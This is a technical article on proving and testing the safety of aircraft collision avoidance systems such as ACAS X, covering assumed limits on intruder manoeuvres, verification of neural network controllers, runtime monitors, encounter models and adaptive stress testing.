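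Safeability fixes this by rejecting "Do Not Descend" at 15 seconds, while a climb can still work. The test requires a follow-up advisory that is safe forever, so the ownship can renew it every ε seconds without getting stuck. In 2016, Jeannin and colleagues had not yet formally proved that their model could always find a follow-up. Cleaveland and colleagues derive that a follow-up always exists from a condition that they prove holds throughout the flight. However, the statement "no NMAC occurs" does not include this guarantee, and it would also be true if the game got stuck.

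A theorem is also vacuous for any encounter in which the safe region is empty. In Model 3, this happens for the mildest advisories when a level intruder has not yet passed. The constants can also make a theorem vacuous. If the intruder can accelerate as hard as the ownship, nothing satisfies the inequality in Model 2, so the theorem is true of that pair of aircraft whatever they do.

### Checking a theorem for emptiness

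A reader can check for these problems without following the proof, starting by finding one set of numbers that satisfies all the assumptions at once. For Model 7, *a*_lo = g/4, *a*_up = *a*_max = g/2, *c* = g/10 and ε = 5 seconds satisfy them, because *a*_lo + 2*c* is then 0.45g. The airliners at 21,000 feet, with an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, are an example of a state inside the safe region.

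One example proves only that the assumptions are consistent. For the theorem to be useful, its region must also include the encounters that the system will meet, at the distances where pilots would accept an alert. A theorem that applies only when the ownship is at least six nautical miles from every intruder may not be vacuous, but it won't help much in a busy terminal area.

The remaining check is to find out who loses when each test in the formula fails. The table does this for Model 7.

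| What the test requires | Who loses if it fails | What the reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory is safeable | Intruder's side | An advisory always exists that passes |
| The estimate *c*_o is at least zero | Ownship | The lower limit is high enough to cover the real intruder |
| The ownship's acceleration is within *a*_max | Ownship | The aircraft can really accelerate this hard |
| The intruder's acceleration is within *c*_o | Intruder | Every acceleration up to *c* remains legal |

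In a game proof, tests on the intruder can make the theorem vacuous, because each one excludes some intruders and a careless one can exclude them all. An impossible test on the ownship's own choice cannot have this effect, because the ownship would lose. In a hybrid system proof, which has only one player, any failed test discards the flight, so an impossible test on the ownship can make the theorem vacuous too.

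### What the extra freedom costs to prove

Cleaveland and colleagues report the number of steps in each proof script and the time that KeYmaera X takes to check it.

| Advisory must be | Intruder flies straight | Intruder climbs and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Safe forever | 163 steps, 18 s | 196 steps, 35 s |
| Safe until ε | 540 steps, 112 s | 724 steps, 319 s |
| Safeable | 3,402 steps, 1,786 s | 2,782 steps, 1,404 s |

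Model 3, with its variable closure rate, takes 242 steps and 35 seconds.

Freeing the intruder adds 20% to the number of proof steps when advisories must be safe forever, and 34% when they must be safe until ε. In the safeable models, however, the proof for the freer intruder is shorter. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to what they had learned from Model 6 about limiting the number of separate cases. They advise readers to treat all the figures with caution, because the same theorem can have a long proof or a short one.

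For an intruder that flies straight, allowing the system to correct its advice multiplies the number of proof steps by 21 and the checking time by 99. The proof must combine two advisories, two extreme paths and a possible change of direction, and each combination leads to its own inequalities. The computer spends much of its time on failed attempts to solve these inequalities. In Model 7, the attempts take 1,163 seconds in total, of which the successful ones take 247.

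The slowest proof takes half an hour to check, and a computer has to check it only once. A more serious drawback of covering a freer intruder is that the theorem's limit on the intruder's acceleration falls from g/4 to g/8. The models still lack a safeable theorem for an intruder that changes its closure rate, which Cleaveland and colleagues leave to future work.

### Detecting a broken assumption in flight

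The assumptions of a finished proof can be used to define a monitor, a program on board the ownship that compares each new measurement with what the model allows. According to KeYmaera X's *Publications*, the prover can generate such monitors itself, using a method called ModelPlex.

For the acceleration limit, the comparison is simple. If the relative climb rate changes from *v*₁ to *v*₂ in a time Δ*t*, and the ownship's own acceleration *a*_o is constant, then the intruder's average acceleration was

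*a*_o − (*v*₂ − *v*₁)/Δ*t*.

If this is outside the range from −*c* to *c*, the intruder has broken the limit. A similar monitor could compare the closure rate with *v*_max, or check that the ownship's pilot is still on or above the nominal trajectory.

Average acceleration can hide short bursts. An intruder that accelerates upwards at g/4 for half a second and then downwards at g/4 for another half second has an average acceleration of zero, though it moves only about two feet in that time. Measurement errors matter more. If each climb rate is uncertain by 2 ft/s and the readings are one second apart, the error in the acceleration can reach 4 ft/s², or about g/8, which is the entire limit in Model 7. Averaging over a longer period reduces the error but delays the alarm.

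The delay leaves the ownship with less height. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second when ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min. The ownship assumes that *c* is g/8 and accelerates at 3g/8, but the intruder climbs with an acceleration of g/4. If the assumption had been right, an initial separation of 4,950 feet would have been enough. If the monitor takes two seconds to notice the mistake and the ownship then accelerates at g/2, the ownship needs about 5,600 feet, or about 6,100 if the monitor takes five seconds.

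After an alarm, the system can raise the limit *c* and test the current state again. If the state passes, the theorem applies from then on with the new limit. If it fails, as it would for an ownship that started 5,000 feet away, no theorem guarantees an escape, and ACAS X can only issue the advisory that looks best.

A monitor also gives no reason to trust the new limit. An intruder that has just accelerated harder than expected may do so again, so the cautious limit is the greatest acceleration its type of aircraft can produce. For an agile intruder, that may be more than the ownship can match, and the theorem's assumptions would then fail no matter how early the alarm came.

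## Bounded intruders in proofs about neural network controllers

A safe-region test works the same way whether a table or a neural network chose the advisory. Engineers became interested in neural networks because the ACAS X tables are too large for most aircraft computers. A neural network is a formula with many thousands of adjustable numbers, which a training program tunes until the outputs match a set of examples, which for ACAS X are the table entries.

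### Compressing the tables

The table of turn advisories for ACAS Xu originally took hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that removing entries where neighbouring scores barely differ made it 180 times smaller. The reduced table still had 120 million grid points with five scores each, or more than 2 GB. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues wanted a version of the table under 120 MB that would run on existing ones. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, estimate that the reduced table needs at least 4 GB, while a recent flight management computer has only 512 MB.

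The compressed prototype consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes in the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It produces a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which asks for no manoeuvre, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 neurons, arranged in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The 45 networks together take up about 2.4 MB.

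Training the networks was difficult because a small error in a score can change the advice. If the best advisory's score is 0.1 better than the next, an error of 0.2 can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily when they could change the ranking of advisories. A network trained with an ordinary measure of error preserved the table's turn advisories 72 to 74% of the time, while one trained with the new measure preserved them 90 to 94% of the time. In simulated encounters, the networks did better than the table on most measures because they smooth out jumps between grid points. But they disagree with the table in some situations, so checking the table no longer shows whether the system is safe.

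### One output or a whole encounter

In 2017, researchers at Stanford built Reluplex, a program that proves properties of such networks. A collaborator at Intel Labs described the project in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017). The main difficulty is that each of the 300 neurons either passes on its total or outputs zero, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard technique for linear inequalities, to neurons of this kind. It searches for an input that breaks a stated property. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

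The team wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, which choose the advisory with the lowest score. The first, as described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) quotes another property, which requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

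The properties became a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them as 186 problems, each with a 116-second limit. In the original work, some problems took days and others never finished.

All ten are open-loop properties, which means that each concerns a single output of a network. A network can satisfy them and still cause a collision. Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and the network's output alternates every second between a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Every output is a turn, as the property requires, but the ownship's heading never changes by more than 3 degrees, so it flies almost straight at the intruder.

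A closed-loop property concerns the whole encounter, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft move, and the network gives new advice based on their new positions. A closed-loop proof therefore needs a limit on the intruder's manoeuvres. An open-loop proof involves no movement, so it needs no such limit, and neither does the proof about the well-clear monitor.

### Following every encounter forwards

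Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simplified systems because parts of ACAS X were not public. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns.

For VerticalCAS, the analysis first splits all possible encounters into 653,600 cells. Each cell covers a small range of relative heights, ownship climb rates and times until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A program called Reluval then finds every advisory that the network could give anywhere in a cell. This took 52.5 million queries and about five and a half hours of computing. The analysis then assumes that the network could give any of a cell's advisories at any point in that cell.

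The next step is to calculate where the aircraft could be one second later. Suppose that in one cell the intruder is flying level, 200 to 210 feet above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 5 feet per second. If the advisory is to descend and the pilot accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s², the intruder will be 201.1 to 216.1 feet above the ownship a second later. If the network might also output "clear of conflict" somewhere in the cell, the pilot may accelerate up or down by as much as 3 ft/s², and the range for that advisory is 193.5 to 211.5 feet.

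The program marks every cell that overlaps either range, then repeats this from all the marked cells. The marked cells make up the reachable set, which contains every situation that could arise. If the set includes an NMAC, the check fails. Otherwise the program continues until the set stops changing, and the result then holds for all later times. For VerticalCAS, the set stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation. The extra time matters because an intruder flying at the same speed might stay alongside.

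The method marks a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft can reach only a corner of it, so the computed reachable set is too large. An NMAC outside the set is therefore impossible, but one inside it may be impossible too, so a failed check does not prove that an NMAC can occur.

### How the limits widen the reachable set

The intruder's limits affect the step in which the aircraft move. If the intruder in the example could accelerate vertically at up to g/8, the range after a descend advisory would be 199.1 to 218.1 feet instead of 201.1 to 216.1. This adds only two feet on each side, but the intruder's vertical speed also becomes uncertain, so the added uncertainty in its position grows with the square of the time. The intruder could be 200 feet above or below its original path after 10 seconds, and 800 feet after 20 seconds. The network responds as the positions change, but the program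 has to track every possible position.

Julian and Kochenderfer kept the intruder level and removed its climb rate from the networks' inputs. A proof that let the intruder climb or descend would need a new variable for its climb rate. If that variable had as many divisions as the ownship's climb rate, the number of cells would rise to 28 million.

In the vertical case, they varied the ownship pilot's response. They allowed the pilot's acceleration to differ from its expected value by a margin, and widened the margin until the check failed.

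| Permitted difference in the ownship's acceleration | Smallest vertical gap when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | No |

The proof therefore covers a wide range of pilot responses to a first climb advisory, with accelerations anywhere from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², but it does not cover any vertical movement by the intruder.

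A three-second pilot delay made many NMACs reachable. When the pilot followed an old advisory and passed through the intruder's altitude, the network reversed its advice, and the delay allowed this to happen repeatedly. Adding a rule against a second reversal removed these NMACs.

In HorizontalCAS the margin applies to both aircraft. The ownship flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. With no margin, the intruder flies straight, and Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart. The check used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It failed when they increased the margin slightly. They then trained new networks from a table with a smaller penalty for alerting. These networks alert more often, and with them the check succeeded when the intruder could turn at up to 0.2 degrees per second.

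That is a bank of little more than one degree, but an intruder turning this gently for a minute ends up about 1,160 feet from its straight path, which is more than the whole separation in the first proof. The calculation that produced the table allowed random intruder turns of up to one degree per second. This was possible because the calculation weights each NMAC by its probability, whereas the proof must exclude every NMAC, however unlikely.

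Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify the system when both aircraft flew at the same speed. The oversized cells let the modeled intruder get closer than a real one could, until the reachable set included an NMAC. They add that the method cannot guarantee safety when the intruder has at least as much control as the ownship, because the intruder can then chase the ownship.

### Collisions with an intruder that flies straight

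Bak and Tran examined the 45 networks of the compressed prototype. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

Their program works backwards from every possible NMAC. It finds all the states one second earlier from which the network's advice would lead there, then the states a second before those, and so on. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than ten nautical miles apart, at which distance the system is not yet active, there is a complete path from a normal start to an NMAC. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, so it has to run the network only once for each rounded state.

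A path found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran simulated each suspicious encounter again with the original networks and unrounded values. They found real NMACs within about a minute of computing.

In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the network commands a turn immediately, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Another is more troubling because the ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turns it back into danger. In a third, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the NMAC. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, so the angle the network receives jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the change in advice.

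These are disproofs, and they do not depend on a hostile pilot. Like the "Do Not Climb" failure in the ACAS X table, they remain valid when the intruder is free to manoeuvre.

Random simulation would have found few of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that the backward search found. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 NMACs on average, nearly all with a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In 150 million such encounters, no NMAC involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an ownship flying at 882 feet per second.

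Bak and Tran obtained a proof by restricting the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots), well above the cruising speed of most jets. At 964 feet per second they found another real NMAC. The proof covers only the system with rounded inputs and an intruder that flies straight. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, move 2,400 feet relative to each other in that time, so an NMAC could begin and end between two checks.

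In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, including Bak and Tran, proved the prototype safe in ten encounters. They used the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude, kept both speeds constant, and let the starting positions vary within a limited area. The NMACs that Bak and Tran found begin elsewhere, so they don't contradict this result. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that their ten cases are not meant to cover every encounter.

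### A network that plays against the intruder

Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, let the intruder manoeuvre throughout, but in a much simpler setting. Two aircraft on a screen fly towards each other at equal, constant horizontal speeds. At every time step, each chooses a vertical acceleration, up to 0.2 pixels per second squared for the ownship and 0.15 for the intruder, which tries to hit the ownship. In Model 2's terms, the ownship therefore has a reserve *a*_lo of at most 0.05.

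Genin and colleagues trained a small network to control the ownship. To verify it, they calculated which situations are critical, meaning that the ownship can still escape a worst-case intruder, but only with the right acceleration now. In each critical situation, the acceleration the network outputs must lie within certain bounds. These bounds already account for everything the intruder might do later, so the network's outputs can be checked one at a time.

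Of 23.2 million small cubes of possible situations, 185,000 were critical. The network passed in only 21,400 of those, or about 12%. More than 90% of the remaining critical cubes contained a counterexample. Yet fewer than one in ten randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube, so ordinary testing would mostly have missed the problem.

These failures carry less weight than Bak and Tran's because they depend on an intruder that exploits the mistake, which an intruder flying straight might never do. But a full proof would have been stronger than any of the other proofs about networks, although it would have applied to aircraft measured in pixels.

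### A proved safe region as the network's specification

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from the safe region that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for an intruder in straight flight. Their proof gives a test for advisories and shows that an encounter inside the region stays inside as long as each new advisory passes. The paper then has to show only that the network never chooses an advisory that fails the test. This is an open-loop question, so tools that check single network outputs can answer it without following the aircraft through the encounter, and the answer holds for encounters of any length.

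The boundary of the safe region is curved, but those tools accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curves with straight pieces and check every apparent failure against the exact formula. The check was essential for one network, because the approximation alone produced false alarms.

VerticalCAS uses a different neural network depending on the previous advisory. The method was applied to these networks, which have 270 neurons each. The intruder was in level flight, and the aircraft were between 6 and 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

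| Previous advisory | Result with a level intruder | Regions containing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Climb | Proved safe | None |
| Do Not Descend | Proved safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Failed | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Failed | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Failed | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Failed | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Failed | 5,259 |
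| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Failed | 7,846 |

A counterexample here is an advisory that is not safe forever but may still be safeable. Some counterexamples do lead to an NMAC. In one encounter that Teuber and colleagues plot, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min when the network reverses the advice to a descent, and an avoidable NMAC follows six seconds later.

The two successes are limited. Teuber and colleagues ignored "clear of conflict", so a network that wrongly gives that output can still pass. Each network also keeps control only until the advisory changes. If the "Do Not Climb" network advises a climb at 1,500 ft/min, a network that failed verification makes the next decision.

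Two networks passed with level intruders, but Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both in a partial search with climbing or descending intruders.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The closed-loop tools have become fast, but their standard aircraft problem still has a level intruder. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem in which the ownship descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below, starting 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. One tool, CORA, proved three of the eight versions safe and found violations in the other five, each in under a quarter of a second. Half of the versions assume the worst acceleration, but by the ownship's pilot rather than the intruder. The test covers only the first ten seconds and counts any vertical gap under 100 feet as a violation. A violation occurs at least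 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so it is not yet an NMAC.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* likewise sets the intruder's vertical rate to zero, following earlier work in which only the ownship acted to avoid the collision.

Christensen and colleagues instead make the network agree with the table. They run the network on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever it gets one wrong. In flight, the system consults this list of corrections first. The networks they recommend match at least 97% of the table's entries, so the list is short enough for the combined system to fit on current hardware. For HorizontalCAS, it takes almost a thousand times less space than the table.

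This guarantees that the system reproduces the table at the grid points, including any bad advice in the table, but it does not establish how an encounter ends. In the study's HorizontalCAS table, both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify the case of equal speeds. The full ACAS X tables are up to ten thousand times larger than the ones Christensen and colleagues compressed.

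In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) apply the logic behind Teuber and colleagues' method to cars. They prove that a car in a single lane can avoid the cars ahead and behind for a journey of any length, even if reaction time and braking force vary. They also find many counterexamples that point to faults in the simulator supplied for training the network.

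For aircraft, the shield that Feng and colleagues tested in 2025 comes closer to covering a manoeuvring intruder. Their model includes vertical intruder accelerations of up to 3 m/s², or about 0.3 g. The guarantee comes from the shield, so it doesn't require a proof about the trained program underneath. In the simulations, however, each intruder kept a single acceleration for the whole encounter.

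## How the assumed limits compare with real flight

Cleaveland and colleagues leave *c* and *v*_max as symbols, so anyone who applies their theorems to real aircraft has to choose the values. One possible source is the design of TCAS, which, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, should protect any two aircraft that close horizontally at up to 1,200 knots and vertically at up to 10,000 ft/min.

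The table compares these figures with the limits in the proofs and with what aircraft do. The 4,800 ft/min climb and the 4.5° per second turn come from rare encounters in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), generated with a statistical model of US radar tracks. Most of the other performance figures are typical values.

| | Limit on the intruder in the proofs | TCAS | Real aircraft |
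|---|---|---|---|
| Closure rate | Constant, up to 1,000 knots (Jeannin and colleagues); variable, up to *v*_max (Model 3) | Up to 1,200 knots | 900 knots for two jets cruising head-on |
| Vertical speed | Constant, up to 5,000 ft/min (Jeannin and colleagues); no limit (Model 2) | Up to 10,000 ft/min for both aircraft combined | Light aircraft 700 ft/min; airliner after take-off 3,000 ft/min; rare encounter 4,800 ft/min |
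| Vertical acceleration | At most g/4 (Model 2); less than g/8 (Model 7) | Projects a straight path | Airliner structure can bear at least 1.5 g more than in level flight |
| Turn rate | 0.2° per second (HorizontalCAS); no limit (Model 3) | Projects a straight path | Airliner at 250 knots 2.5° per second; rare encounter 4.5° per second |

Closure rate is the easiest limit to justify. A *v*_max of 1,200 knots covers any pair of airliners, and in the Model 3 climb example it raises the minimum distance from 9,400 feet to about 11,800. A limit on vertical speed is almost as easy to justify. Two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 5,000 ft/min each just reach the TCAS limit, so Model 2 would lose little practical value if it capped the intruder's climb at 5,000 ft/min.

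### Physical limits and pilots' habits

A limit on vertical acceleration is harder to choose. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest using the physical capability of the intruder's type, but that is far too high to be useful. An airliner's structure must withstand at least 2.5 g. Level flight accounts for 1 g of that, which leaves 1.5 g for accelerating upwards, six times the *c* that Model 2 allows with its usual values.

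Raising *a*_max to the ownship's structural limit doesn't solve the problem when both aircraft are of the same type, because *c* then equals *a*_max and the theorem is vacuous. For two similar aircraft, *c* has to describe how pilots usually fly rather than what their aircraft can do, so it is a statistical limit that a pilot can exceed.

### Warning times and margins

The proofs also require more warning time than TCAS gives at some altitudes. The FAA lists alert thresholds of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude. With a five-second pilot delay and an intruder that accelerates at g/4, the Model 2 ownship took 23.6 seconds to get 100 feet clear, which is within the longest threshold but exceeds the shortest.

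To allow for the unexpected, TCAS aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, although 100 feet would be enough to avoid an NMAC. Suppose the projected gap is 300 feet and the ownship flies as projected. An intruder that suddenly accelerates towards it at g/4 needs about seven seconds to use up the spare 200 feet, so a manoeuvre that begins less than about seven seconds before closest approach cannot cause an NMAC. With a projected gap of 700 feet, the margin lasts about 12 seconds.

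In US monitoring, about 55% of TCAS advisories required pilots only to watch their vertical speed, about 20% required them to reduce it, and about 25% required them to climb or descend. The winning strategy in Model 2 is far more demanding because the ownship never stops accelerating.

### Encounter models built from radar tracks

A simulation does not need a hard limit on the intruder's manoeuvres if it has a probability for each one. These probabilities come from an encounter model. According to Katz and colleagues, developers build this model by searching radar tracks for aircraft that came near each other, extracting variables such as altitude and speed, and fitting a probability distribution to them.

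The distribution must preserve the relationships between variables. Suppose 30% of aircraft in the data fly at high altitude, and 90% of those are fast, while only 10% of the lower aircraft are. Then 7% of all aircraft are both low and fast. If a model drew altitude and speed independently, nearly 24% of its aircraft would be low and fast, and a developer would spend much of the simulation on encounters that rarely happen.

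A Bayesian network stores such connections compactly. It consists of a diagram, with arrows to each variable from the ones that directly influence it, and a table of probabilities for each variable. To generate an aircraft, a program picks an altitude at random, then picks a speed using the probabilities listed for that altitude, and so on through the remaining variables.

Encounter models usually have two of these networks. One supplies the starting positions and speeds of both aircraft. The other, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probabilities for the next time step based on the current one. It can therefore represent an aircraft that is likely to keep climbing once it has begun to climb. The random intruder inside ACAS X instead has accelerations that are independent from one time step to the next.

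Correlated models generate the two aircraft's paths together, because a controller may already have intervened. They are used when both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. Uncorrelated models draw each path separately and are used for aircraft that fly by sight with no controller coordinating them. Katz and colleagues mention models for gliders, balloons, air ambulances and small drones. When a new kind of aircraft has too few recorded flights, modellers have to rely on expert judgement.

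### The risk ratio

To judge a collision avoidance system, developers can simulate the same set of encounters with the system switched off and then with it switched on. The risk ratio is

risk ratio = (probability of an NMAC with the system) / (probability of an NMAC without it).

If 1,000 encounters in a set end in an NMAC without the system and 125 do with it, the risk ratio is 12.5%. This matches the estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it. When both aircraft carry it and both pilots comply, the factor is about 62, which gives a risk ratio of 1.6%. A cooperating intruder therefore reduces the risk by almost another factor of eight, about as much as the ownship's equipment does.

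The 125 remaining NMACs may include some that the system caused. In the "Do Not Climb" case from the ACAS X table, for example, the aircraft would have passed safely without the advisory. A system can cause a few NMACs and still have a low risk ratio if it prevents many more.

Results also depend on which encounters are in the set. Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA results for TCAS and a late version of ACAS X. In nearly six million encounters from the US model, the chance of an NMAC was about one in 4,600 with TCAS and one in 5,700 with ACAS X, or about 20% lower with ACAS X. In another set of 100,000 encounters, the chances were one in 24 and one in 53, or 54% lower with ACAS X.

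### A sustained climb in a proof and in a simulation

The results of proofs and simulations differ most for manoeuvres that are possible but extremely rare. Suppose two airliners are cruising towards each other 1,000 feet apart vertically, which is routine. The lower one, the intruder, begins accelerating upwards continuously at g/4. Just under 15 seconds later, it is only 100 feet below the ownship and climbing at more than 7,000 ft/min.

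If *c* is g/4, a proof has to cover this climb as well as level flight, so it cannot show that an ownship that stays level is safe unless the aircraft pass each other within 15 seconds. Capping the intruder's climb at 5,000 ft/min would add only one second. ACAS X would not need to alert this early if it could wait and correct its advice later, as in Model 7, but Model 7 requires *c* to be below g/8.

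A simulation would almost certainly never include this climb. The random intruder in the earlier example has an acceleration with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². After 15 seconds, the standard deviation of its altitude is about 100 feet, so the probability of a 900-foot rise is about one in five billion billion. Airline pilots don't fly like that, so the simulation is the better guide for this manoeuvre.

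The random intruder is the worse guide, however, to the first three seconds of the same climb. A pilot should respond to a climb advisory by accelerating upwards at g/4 for about three seconds, until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 ft/min. The random intruder accelerates upwards that hard for three seconds only about once in 20 million tries. A simulation will include the manoeuvre often enough only if its developers have modelled the advisory that prompts it.

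Even with a perfect encounter model, a simulation can miss a failure by chance. If a certain kind of NMAC occurs once in ten million encounters, a simulation of six million encounters is slightly more likely to miss it than to find it.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Deliberately simulating extreme encounters can expose rare failures, but it doesn't show which of those encounters are likely to happen. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed about 8.4 million simulated TCAS encounters in which vertical speeds, accelerations and planned separations ranged somewhat beyond their typical values.

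Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. The search program controls the random events in a simulated encounter, such as when each pilot turns or climbs. It gives each complete path a score, which in simplified form is

score = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ + (a bonus if there is an NMAC, or minus the miss distance if there isn't).

Here *p*₁ is the probability density of the events in the first second, *p*₂ that of the events in the next, and so on. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so among the paths that end in an NMAC, the most likely one scores highest. Until the search finds an NMAC, the miss distance guides it towards one. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of a path and concentrates on those that have scored well so far.

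The adversary in this search has no fixed limit on acceleration, but every unlikely move lowers its score. With the random intruder from the earlier example, each second at g/4 lowers the score by 3.6 compared with flying straight, while a second at g/8 lowers it by only 0.9. Reaching a 1,500 ft/min climb therefore lowers the score by about 11 at g/4 and 5.6 at g/8, even though the gentler climb takes twice as long to build up, so the search will select the gentler climb if there is time. A proof with *c* set to g/4 allows both climbs equally and excludes any acceleration above g/4.

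Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. In their main test, both aircraft carried the system, the sensors were perfect, and both pilots followed every advisory after the standard delay of five or three seconds. Across 100 encounters, the program found an NMAC in 18. The starting positions were already likely to lead to an NMAC and the program searched for ways to cause one, so this result is not a failure rate.

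In several of the 18 encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot flew hard in the wrong direction before complying, although ACAS X handled most cases of this. Some NMACs began with two aircraft flying level at different altitudes, and then one suddenly accelerated towards the other just before they passed. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because the model omits the traffic alerts that warn pilots before an advisory. They add that designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in these cases, but it would then alert pilots more often.

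They searched 100 encounters between three aircraft and found 25 NMACs. In some, conflicting coordination messages led ACAS X to instruct all three pilots to fly at the same vertical rate, so the aircraft closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem. It could not appear in any of Cleaveland and colleagues' seven models, because each contains only two aircraft.

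A variant of the method runs two simulators side by side and looks for encounters in which one system fails and the other doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not, and 39 on which the reverse was true. The 28 paths came from only 10 of the starting positions, and the other 39 came from 22.

Many of the ACAS X failures involved an aircraft that turned while climbing or descending very fast. In one, an aircraft climbed at more than 4,800 ft/min during a turn, and TCAS prevented the NMAC by alerting both pilots earlier. This aircraft had to change its vertical speed when ACAS X told its pilot to level off. Model 3 covers an intruder that turns while climbing at a steady rate, but no theorem of Cleaveland and colleagues covers an intruder that turns while changing its vertical speed. Lee and colleagues point out that even the strongest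 climb advisory may not keep an aircraft above another that is climbing faster. Model 2 cannot represent that problem because it doesn't limit the ownship's vertical speed.

If a search finds no near mid-air collision (NMAC), there may be none, or the program may have missed one. A proof would rule out NMACs, but only for intruders that stay within its assumed limits.

### How pilots respond to advisories

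The proofs and most of the simulations assume that the ownship's pilot follows the advisory. In practice, pilots occasionally manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and their response affects TCAS's performance more than any other factor.

A theorem that assumes a g/4 response within five seconds does not cover these pilots, or those who respond later or more gently. An analyst could cover many of the late or gentle responses by choosing a longer delay and a weaker acceleration in the proof by Jeannin and colleagues, but this would shrink the safe region. No choice of delay and acceleration covers a pilot who goes the wrong way and never corrects it.

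Even pilots who follow official advice may respond too gently. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* quotes guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, on how to achieve an acceleration of about g/4. Under this guidance, pilots should take about five seconds to change pitch enough to alter vertical speed by 1,500 ft/min. At 250 knots, this means raising or lowering the nose by about four degrees.

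An aircraft that goes from level flight to 1,500 ft/min in five seconds has an average acceleration of only 0.16 g. If the acceleration is steady, the ownship needs 6.5 seconds to gain 100 feet instead of 5.6, not counting the delay. At a closure rate of 800 feet per second, the advisory must come when the aircraft are about 5,700 feet apart instead of 4,950.

Compliance varies in degree, and investigators need a consistent way to judge it. The *TCAS RA pilot compliance online assessment tool* compares a pilot's change in vertical speed with the standard response. The user enters the type of advisory, whether it was the first or a later one, and the vertical speed when it appeared. Someone checking whether a theorem applied to a recorded flight would need much the same information.

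### Überlingen and the reversal problem

The intruder that descended over Überlingen in 2002 against its climb advisory was probably well within Model 2's limits, since an ordinary descent needs an acceleration much less than g/4. However, the theorem can require the ownship to descend faster than the 2,500 ft/min of the strongest advisory. If the intruder is descending at 1,500 ft/min and the ownship has a relative advisory to descend 1,500 ft/min faster, the ownship must reach 3,000 ft/min.

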